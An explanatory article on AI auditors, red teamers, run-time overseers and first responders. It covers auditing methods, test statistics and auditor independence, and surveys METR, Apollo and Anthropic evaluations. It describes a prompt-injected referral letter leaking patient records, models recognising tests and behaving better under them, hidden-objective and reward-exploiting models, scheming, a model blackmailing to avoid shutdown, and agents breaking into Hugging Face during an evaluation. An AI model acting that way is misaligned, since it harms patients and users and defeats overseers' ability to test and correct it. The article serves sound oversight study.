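# Human auditors, adversarial testers and first responders for AI systems

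## What auditors, adversarial testers and first responders do

An auditor works outside the team that built an AI system, examines evidence and reports whether stated claims about the system hold. An adversarial tester, or red teamer, tries to make the system fail or cause harm so that its makers can fix faults before they cause harm in use. When a system is failing in use, a first responder takes charge, confirms the failure, limits the harm and restores safe operation. A fourth role, the run-time overseer, watches the system as it runs or approves its actions, and can intervene. These are kinds of work rather than job titles, and one person in a small organisation may do two of them.

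### Origins

Auditing, adversarial testing and first response are all older than AI. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several, and more than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to that association and want AI to have an equivalent before its first disaster. The United States began inspecting steamboats earlier, under an 1838 law that had federal judges appoint inspectors in each port. Accidents continued, and in 1852 Congress passed a tougher law that put nine supervising inspectors over the local ones, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*. By the estimates in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explosions fell sharply at first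 after the 1852 law but not after the 1838 one, though boilers had been growing safer per person-mile from the beginning. Adversarial testing came from military war games by way of cybersecurity. In its original form, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), a designated team played the enemy and also challenged its own side's assumptions. First response is modeled on the incident command system, which fire agencies developed after the California fires of 1970. Those fires killed 16 people and destroyed 700 structures in 13 days, by the count in FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*. The agencies had incompatible radios, different terminology and unclear lines of authority, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)*. Under the new system, one incident commander usually sets the objectives, and everyone has a designated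 supervisor.

### The system they check

Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent to handle its appointments and patient records. The agent is built on a model, a program that turns an input, such as a patient's message, into an output, such as a reply. The developer trains the model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. During training, a computer uses examples to repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. A checkpoint is a copy of those numbers saved at one moment. Two checkpoints of the same model can behave differently, even when the vendor sells both under the same name.

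An agent is a model with tools and permission to use them. The hospital's agent can open a record, move a booking and send a letter with little or no human direction at each step. Its developer adds safeguards, measures meant to prevent harm, such as a filter that blocks any letter containing another patient's details. Before release, the developer may run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits how it can affect the outside world. Here, the sandbox would be a copy of the booking system filled with invented patients. An evaluation is any exercise that measures what a system can do or how it tends to behave.

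Evaluating only the bare model can miss faults that an agent's tools and permissions introduce. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) says Microsoft's testers try to go beyond model-level tests by imitating real attacks on complete systems. Little evidence about complete agents has been published. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only four had a system card (a developer's account of a system and its risks) written for the agent itself. The developers of 25 products disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Some of those developers may have tested their products without disclosing it, but a hospital choosing among them would have had no way to tell.

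### When each role acts, and whom it can stop

| Role | When | What they look at | What they produce | Whom or what they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Before release, and again at intervals or after major changes | Claims about the system, and the records, tests and staff accounts behind them | A report with conclusions and the conditions under which they hold | Usually nobody directly; others act on the report |
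| Adversarial tester | Mostly before release | The system's behaviour under attack | Demonstrated failures, for repair | Usually nobody; can advise delay |
| Run-time overseer | During use | Individual outputs and actions, and warnings | Approvals, corrections, calls for help | The action in front of them, sometimes the whole system |
| First responder | Once a failure has begun | Signs of harm, logs, connected systems | Containment, a working service, a record of events | The failing system, if the organisation has granted that power beforehand |

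*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the auditor's work at the companies with the most capable AI systems into verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in a training run. Evaluation means measuring the system, or the organisation around it, and in an audit the auditor compares the result with a standard. Verification alone would be too lenient, because a company could claim only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system", and an auditor would have to agree that it had.

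Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to do the audit for two reasons. People in a close-knit team tend to silence their doubts and explain warnings away, and a company in a hurry to release has a motive to accept weak evidence. An auditor who depends on the company for income can have the same motive. Brundage and colleagues also want the audit report to state when its conclusions expire, because a change to the model or the software around it can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

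A tester tries to produce a reproducible failure, which proves that a fault exists. A week without one proves little, because a different tester might have succeeded. People disagree about when testing should start. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticizes many companies for testing only what they have already built, whereas the older practice helped decide whether a project should go ahead at all. Design changes also cost more after release. At the hospital, a tester in the planning meeting could have asked why one agent needs both to read letters from strangers and to open any patient's record.

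The power to stop varies more than anything else in the table. The U.S. Congress's 1852 Act barred officials from giving a passenger steamboat its papers until it met the Act's provisions, so a failed inspection could keep a boat in port. AI assessors with inside access generally work under private contracts, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Firefighting comes closer to stop authority, the power to halt something without first asking permission. The incident commander runs the operation, but the U.S. Forest Service also lists a safety officer with authority to stop unsafe acts.

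### Four faults in one agent

Imagine that the hospital's agent has four separate faults.

The vendor tested the privacy filter on an earlier checkpoint and then trained the model further, but it states that it tested the version the hospital runs. An auditor finds this by comparing the test log with the identifier of the installed checkpoint. The other three would probably see nothing, because the fault is a lack of evidence that the filter works, and the filter may be working perfectly well.

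The agent also treats text in an incoming referral letter as an instruction from the hospital. A hostile sender could use this to obtain someone else's record. An adversarial tester checks for this weakness by planting a hostile letter in the sandbox and watching what the agent does. An auditor who checked only the vendor's claims could find them all true and still miss the weakness, because the vendor claimed nothing about hostile letters. The weakness also stays hidden in daily use until somebody exploits it.

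The agent proposes to cancel a follow-up scan as a duplicate, though the doctor ordered the two scans for different reasons. The nurse who approves cancellations, acting as the run-time overseer, reads the notes and refuses. An auditor could still confirm the vendor's claimed error rate with this error included. An adversarial tester looking for serious attacks is unlikely to try this patient's combination of orders, and nobody calls a first responder about one scan.

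Months later, another supplier updates the records system overnight and changes how it stores dates. The agent begins moving appointments to the wrong days. The auditor and the tester finished their work before the update existed, and the nurse sees the changes one at a time, when each looks plausible. The first responder takes calls from three clinics and concludes that the problems are connected. As containment, the responder withdraws the agent's permission to change bookings before anyone knows the cause. The clinics work from printed lists while the investigation begins.

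Real faults don't divide so neatly among these roles. An alert nurse might notice a run of odd dates, and a thorough auditor would ask whether anyone had tested the system with hostile letters.

### Human oversight as one layer

The nurse's job, human oversight, has a research literature, but for years it had no agreed definition. In the summer of 2025, computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers met to work on one at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computing seminars. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues give a short definition of oversight as a human activity of monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to mitigate risks sufficiently.

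*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) later gave a longer definition, in which human oversight is something people do deliberately to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task to a sufficiently low level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates a need. The work often involves several people and organisational levels, and technology may support it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this measure, a nurse who approves 300 cancellations a day without reading them provides ineffective oversight if no harm becomes rarer or milder, even though she fills the role on the organisation chart.

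Gaube and colleagues also describe oversight as a layer "embedded in a larger risk management architecture", because human oversight cannot address every risk. They divide the layer further. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a designer watches results over many patients for drift, a gradual change in how well the model performs, and retrains it if needed. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by ordering retraining after patient reports. Someone who detects a risk they cannot handle can pass it to another layer. If the hospital had assigned someone to watch booking changes in aggregate, that person might have noticed the date fault before three clinics telephoned.

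Authority has to be divided the same way. In the radiology example, the radiologist can override a single output, while the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions. Gaube and colleagues warn that bad design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control. The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem for high-risk systems. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a lawyer at TU Dresden, explained at the seminar that the Act calls for overseers who can intervene, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output, and who have the competence, training and authority to do so.

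### The arithmetic of layered checks

Several imperfect checks can combine into a good one if they fail independently. Suppose there are 1,000 faults that both an auditor and a tester could find, and each misses 10%. The auditor misses 100. If the tester's misses are unrelated to the auditor's, the tester misses a tenth of those 100, so 10 faults, or 1% of the total, get past both.

Now suppose a fifth of each person's misses have a shared cause. Perhaps the vendor gave both of them the same incomplete list of the systems the agent can reach, so neither checked the agent's connection to the pharmacy. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several checks. It accounts for 2 percentage points of each person's 10, and both people miss those faults. The other 8 points are independent and still multiply. The combined miss rate is 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or about 2.6%. About 26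 faults in 1,000 now get through instead of 10, and 20 of them are due to the incomplete list.

The hospital could hire better people. If both miss rates fall to 5%, with a fifth of the misses still shared, the combined miss rate is 0.01 + 0.04² = 0.0116, or about 1.2%. Or it could keep the same people and have the tester map the agent's connections herself. If that removes the shared cause and her other misses stay independent at the old 10% rate, the combined rate returns to 1%. Removing the shared blind spot lowers the combined rate slightly more here than halving both people's miss rates, and it is probably cheaper. Adding a third checker who uses the same list would only reduce the rate to 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.1%, and no number of further checkers relying on that list could bring it below 2%.

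These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain because missed faults go unreported. The multiplication also applies only to faults that both checks could find. The tester's miss rate for the untested checkpoint is close to 100%, however skilled she is, so a hospital that replaced its auditor with a second tester would check more thoroughly for one kind of fault but overlook another.

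Checkers can easily come to share a source of error without noticing. Two checkers may use the same test data, have the same training or answer to the same manager, and two AI checkers may run on the same underlying model. NIST's *Appendix A*, part of the US standards institute's AI Risk Management Framework, says that the people who verify and validate a system should ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it. This guards against one person's blind spots, but two people using the same incomplete list will still both miss what it leaves out.

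## How an auditor examines an AI system

An audit starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. "The agent protects patient privacy" is too vague, because the hospital and its vendor could look at the same leaked letter and disagree about whether it violates the claim. An auditor would press for a narrower claim, such as that the privacy filter, running with the currently installed checkpoint, blocks at least 99% of letters that contain another patient's details. The auditor and developer then agree on what the auditor can access. The auditor gathers evidence, considers what else could explain it, states a finding with its limits and returns later to check the repairs. In practice, these steps don't always happen in this order, and disagreements about access often turn out to be about the claim.

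### Fixing the claim

A claim may concern a model, a product that uses the model, or the company behind them, and evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the others. To audit a bare model, the auditor gives it questions and tasks and scores the results. To audit the hospital's product, the auditor has to test the model, its tools and the filter together, in the configuration the hospital runs, which is harder to measure. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from model to system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance.

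Auditing a company's safety procedures is closer to investigation than to testing. The auditor reads the written policy, picks a few past warnings and traces each from the first alert to the person who decided what to do about it. A vendor can have an excellent procedure for delaying a release that no one has ever used. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates the most capable AI systems, has moved toward this kind of audit. It announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it would periodically assess each AI company rather than focus on one model at a time.

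An auditor has to break a broad worry into specific claims before checking it. In November 2026 OpenAI engaged Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to examine whether its models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not give models an incentive to do this, that strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. An auditor could gather evidence on the second claim from many conversations with the finished model, but would learn almost nothing from them about what training had rewarded or what models had already tried inside the company.

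### What the auditor may see

The claim therefore determines how much access the auditor needs. Each level of access usually adds to the one before it, from querying a finished system to working among the people who made it.

| Access level | What the auditor works with | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Replies and actions of the finished model or product | Failures that the tests provoke, and roughly how often they occur | Why they occur, and conduct that appears only outside tests |
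| Internals | The numbers inside the model, its activity as it runs, its unedited written reasoning | Clues to the cause of a behaviour | Which part of training produced it |
| Training records | Earlier checkpoints, training data, rewards, logs of developers' interventions | When a behaviour arose and whether training encouraged it | What happened in use afterwards, and what staff made of the warnings |
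| Staff and internal use | Interviews, internal documents, monitoring logs | What the company knew and how it responded | Whatever the company withholds or never noticed |

An auditor who can only query a system has black-box access. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for adding white-box techniques, in which the auditor looks inside the model to learn why it behaves as it does.

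In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective it would not admit to: exploiting flaws in the automated scoring that shapes a model's answers during training. For example, the scoring favoured chocolate in recipes. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers inside it) and its training data, and all three succeeded. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which separate the activity inside a model into patterns a person can try to interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and failed to find the objective.

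There were only four teams, and they differed in their people as well as their access, so the result is at best suggestive about how much the access itself contributed. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of a real product doesn't know that and has no known answer to check the findings against afterward.

Companies now offer auditors different levels of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The first covers narrow investigations, and the second gives evaluators more information and more freedom to publish. In the third, six METR employees work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer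 data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

Auditors are also limited by time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. It received four and narrowed its assessment, NPR reported, citing SecureBio's own disclosure. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. In four days, an auditor can run existing tests but has little chance to design new ones to investigate unexpected results.

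### How many tests are enough

If a fault shows up in a fraction *f* of cases, *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a fault that occurs in 1% of cases, 100 tests give a 63% chance of catching it, and it takes 299 to reach 95%.

When *n* tests find no failure, the same formula gives an upper bound on the fault rate, which is the highest rate still reasonably consistent with that result. At that rate, a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *f*)^*n* to 0.05 gives an *f* of about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. So 300 clean letters would barely support the hospital's 99% claim. One leak among the 300 raises the upper bound to roughly 1.6%, and the auditor would need about 470 letters with only that one leak to bring it back down to 1%.

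Even 300 clean tests can't rule out a leak rate just under 1%. If the hospital sends 2,000 such letters a week, that rate would mean nearly 20 leaks a week. To show that leaks happen no more than once a week, the auditor would need around 6,000 clean tests.

This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and that someone notices every failure. If the auditor produced the 300 letters by changing names in ten templates, they may be little better evidence than ten tests, and ten clean tests are compatible with a fault rate of 26%. If the person scoring the letters spots only half the leaks, the auditor needs about 600 tests instead of 300 to detect the 1% fault. The calculation also applies only to ordinary letters, and a hostile sender will look for the rare kind that triggers the fault and send it every time.

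*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) says that every form of evaluation assumes a system behaves the same way under test as it does in use, and warns that this may not hold for more advanced systems. It gives an early example in which Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, correctly concluded that it was being tested and decided not to misbehave. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, put it at 1–2% for that model and 20.6% for experimental models that had gone through further reinforcement learning, a phase of training in which a model learns from rewards. He also reported that suppressing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it had the opposite effect. This suggests that the awareness was affecting the test results and not just appearing in the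 model's reasoning.

If a model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, but fails 1% of the time in the rest, its failure rate across all tests is 0.1%. An auditor running 300 tests then has about a 26% chance of catching the fault, instead of the 95% chance they would have if the model recognised none of the tests. Restoring the 95% chance would take about 3,000 tests. If the model recognises every test, no number is enough, and the 3/*n* bound describes only how the model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested.

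Researchers disagree about how serious this is for current systems. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current AIs are not gaming their tasks for some very long-term goal. Both could be right, since Mallen is talking about today's models and Selsam is worried about whether anyone will be able to establish the same thing for later ones.

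### Looking back through training

An auditor can also examine how a model was trained, which matters if the finished model can appear safer than it is. Apollo Research argues in *We need 3rd party training run assessments* that testing the final checkpoint will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A training-run assessment would examine intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received, the example data, and what the developer did when warning signs appeared. Suppose a model once earned rewards for hiding a mistake, and the developer then trained it until the hiding no longer showed up. The final checkpoint would look the same whether the habit had gone or had only become harder to detect. With the training records, an auditor would at least know to check whether the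 model still hid mistakes.

The other half of the argument is that an audit just before release can come too late, because companies use their models internally well before then. Hobbhahn, quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), says a capable misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already." That same month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. METR had made a similar argument in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), adding that training is harder to undo than release, since a company can withdraw a model from the public, but someone can steal the model once it exists.

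Apollo has a stake in this argument because it intends to carry out these assessments itself. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. Its case rests partly on the specialised skill of detecting scheming, which evaluators can build up across several companies. The argument is strongest for claims about hidden intentions, but an auditor would not need training records to determine whether the hospital's filter blocks the letter.

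Deeper access has drawbacks, beginning with the risk to confidentiality. A developer's training methods are very valuable to its competitors. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have confidential material to protect. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train its system on them, deliberately or not, which makes the next result much less informative.

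Security is a related problem, because every outside evaluator with sensitive files is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later systematically probed its public-facing infrastructure. METR believed the attackers obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator holding unreleased models or training records would have far more to lose.

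Auditors can also be captured, gradually coming to see things as the company does. Those who need the company's goodwill to come back next year may let a small point go. Even without bad faith, embedded evaluators tend to depend on the company's own tools. An auditor who relies on the company's monitoring logs to learn whether a model misbehaved will miss whatever the monitoring missed, which is a common-cause failure.

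Apollo's assessment at OpenAI led to a dispute over access within weeks. Apollo was to send six people for four months. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the agreement limited them to models, periods and questions settled with OpenAI, and to conversations with staff OpenAI had selected. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was reducing the scope to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial offer. Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with its transcripts and monitors, and could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither man named a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Outsiders therefore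 can't tell where the limit was. But a sample from one stage can't establish that training never rewarded subversion, because that claim covers all of training.

### Testing other explanations

A failed test also needs careful interpretation. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) criticised many studies of scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. It compared them to the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which excited researchers read too much into chimpanzees' signing. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses the best-known example, in which Anthropic's researchers gave models access to a fictional man's emails. The emails showed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept removing the model's other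 options until it happened. The result supports the claim that the model can resort to blackmail under pressure, but it is poor evidence of how often the model would do so in actual use.

An auditor decides beforehand what result would count against the claim being tested, then changes one thing at a time. If a hospital's AI agent leaks a patient's address after reading a hostile referral, the auditor sends the same referral without the hostile sentence. If the address leaks again, the sentence wasn't the cause. The auditor should be just as suspicious of a pass. A privacy filter may have blocked every test letter because it recognises privacy breaches, or because all the letters used the same invented surname. A clean result might also mean that the auditor failed to get the model to try.

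### The finding and the repairs

An auditor may find that the evidence supports the claim, that it contradicts the claim, or that they can't tell. The last finding is uncomfortable to write but is sometimes the only honest one. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion about OpenAI's models. Apollo has committed to listing the questions it couldn't assess, which at least keeps readers from mistaking an omission for approval.

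The finding also needs an expiry date, as Brundage and colleagues call for. Setting one is fairly simple if a deployed model stays the same between updates. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* raises concerns about systems that keep learning in use. Such a system would have no fixed version between updates, so its audit could start to go out of date the same day. Even for a fixed model, UK AISI suggests testing again when the product gains tools such as web search, or when outside developments let users draw more capability from it.

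Developers often respond to criticism during an audit. To review an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts, then asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR critiqued Anthropic's own argument, which is a narrower job than building an independent case. For its review of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, METR (2026) received answers to more than two dozen questions and tried to mark where its conclusions depended on evidence the public couldn't see. It published the original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, which lets readers see what Anthropic altered after the criticism. METR promised another update if the final wording materially affected its opinion.

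After a technical repair, someone has to test the system again. If 12 letters got past the hospital's filter, the vendor could block those 12 without fixing the underlying weakness. The auditor should rerun them and add new letters that exploit the same weakness. The auditor should also send some harmless letters, since a filter that blocks everything would pass the first two tests. Enough false alarms, where the filter blocks harmless letters, will lead the staff to switch it off.

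### METR's pilot with four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR tried auditing companies instead of products. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR examined the risk from AI agents that they use internally. Each company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, then one public report after the companies approved which non-public details it could include. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not anyone was releasing a model.

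METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. The companies received a courtesy draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it said in its summary statement that nothing else important to those conclusions was missing. Any company could also leave silently before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a company left because it disliked its results, and the four companies that willingly took part may not be typical of the industry.

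METR openly described how needing the companies' cooperation affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary good practice, but an outsider can't easily distinguish it from tact when the organisation wants to be invited back. METR stood by its conclusions and said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) nonetheless called periodic company assessments much more promising, for risks from misaligned systems, than assessments of a single model at release.

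### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR's next large study looked at one company, Anthropic, in more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers investigated whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any increase was due to AI doing part of the research. They published their findings on 5 November. The project was separate from the embedded evaluators' work.

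METR had broad access. According to its account, which Mowshowitz quotes, this included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, code output and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic specialists on the question met METR often and helped to collect and analyse the data. They gave METR expertise it could hardly have found elsewhere, but this also meant that the people under study were helping to interpret the evidence. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information.

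METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR based the estimate mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. That index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wider because it is a judgment about capabilities themselves, which the index may measure poorly. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and unusually slow growth before October 2025 may have made later growth look fast by comparison. But further automation of research could make the estimate too low.

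Explaining the increase was harder than measuring it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI, about 80% according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was very uncertain about this attribution and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still spend the week waiting for the same experiment to finish. There was no comparable Anthropic working without AI, so the attribution rests on ruling out other causes and on judgment.

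METR also found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would hold back progress within the next 12 months. It said its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in this conclusion.

Readers can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions covered the detailed description of the data METR had seen and the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and limited how much detail METR could give in its estimates of the acceleration. So an outside statistician can question the choice of index or baseline period, but can't rebuild the estimate of AI's share or judge whether METR overlooked a constraint. METR said the public has to rely on its judgment more than METR considers ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure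 how to interpret some of the redacted evidence, which makes the lack of outside readers a bigger problem.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." That is a serious reason, but it would also suit a company with something to hide. METR's access did allow it to make a check that no public reader could have made. It compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration at the time.

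## Who pays the auditor and who controls the report

A company can influence an audit of itself without anyone lying. It can redact the report, as Anthropic did with METR's study. It can also choose the auditor, pay the fee, select which staff the auditor meets and decide whether to invite the auditor back.

### How the client affects the finding

Suppose the vendor of the hospital's agent pays an auditor $100,000 a year and would normally keep the same auditor for another five years. The auditor discovers that the privacy filter falls short of the claimed 99%. If reporting this raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, the auditor loses an expected $200,000 in fees. If the auditor passes the filter instead, there may be a 5% chance that someone exposes the false report. If exposure would cost the auditor $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000. On money alone, the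 auditor does better by passing the filter unless the chance of exposure is above 20%.

The figures are invented, and few auditors would actually do the calculation. But an auditor can favor the vendor without doing it, by accepting the vendor's explanation for an odd result or running fewer tests in the area that looked worrying. Also, if vendors can choose freely between strict and lenient auditors, the lenient ones will gradually get more of the work, even if no auditor ever changes a finding.

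Finance has examples of both. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and Koivula and Tlaie say the firm ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits to those ratings in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, and she fears they will repeat the mistake.

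Several AI evaluators are nonprofits that take no money from the companies they assess, but they still need those companies to give them access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want the companies to "let us back in." METR could easily afford to lose a client's fee, but its donors cannot give it an unreleased model to examine. It had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026).

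Personal ties to AI companies also matter. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors often come from these companies and may still hold shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope to work for a company they are assessing.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the reports went to the state regulator. In a two-year field experiment with the regulator, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested whether changing these incentives would change what auditors reported (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

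They divided plants at random into two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports proved accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new arrangement were far less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on the more accurate readings.

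Because plants were chosen at random for the new arrangement, the difference can't be due to honest auditors happening to work for cleaner plants. But the economists introduced the changes as a package, and the main comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed. The invented figures above illustrate why a package might be needed. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally removes an auditor's $200,000 incentive to please the client, but gives the auditor no reason to work hard. Suppose copying last year's reading saves $30,000 of effort. With a 2% chance of exposure, the expected cost of copying is only $20,000, so the auditor still gains by it. If back-checks raise the chance to 5%, the expected cost rises to $50,000, which is more than the auditor saves.

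### What carries over to AI

An inspector can compare a pollution reading with a legal limit, and a second inspector can measure again. Some AI claims can be checked in the same way. For example, a second auditor could send the hospital's privacy filter another 300 letters. But there is no legal limit for how far training may encourage a model to work against its developers, and anyone rechecking Apollo's conclusion on that would need the same records from OpenAI. METR's redacted study of Anthropic poses the same difficulty.

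Random assignment also requires a supply of auditors who can substitute for one another. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the ecosystem is "not robust enough right now." Randomly assigning a biology specialist to search for covert behaviour would not help. The Gujarat plants also had to have an audit, whereas an AI company that dislikes a voluntary arrangement can let it lapse.

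An arrangement in which the company neither chooses the auditor nor pays it directly would be easier to copy. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies contribute to a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. They calculate that 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would come to roughly $10 million to $50 million a year, similar to average audit fees at the largest listed American companies. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period.

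A fund of this kind deals with the fee but not with access, because the company would still decide which documents to show. If contributions were voluntary, an offended company could also stop making them. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Both would need the backing of an authority that companies can't leave.

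### Anthropic's pledge and Accenture

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Six days later Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work.

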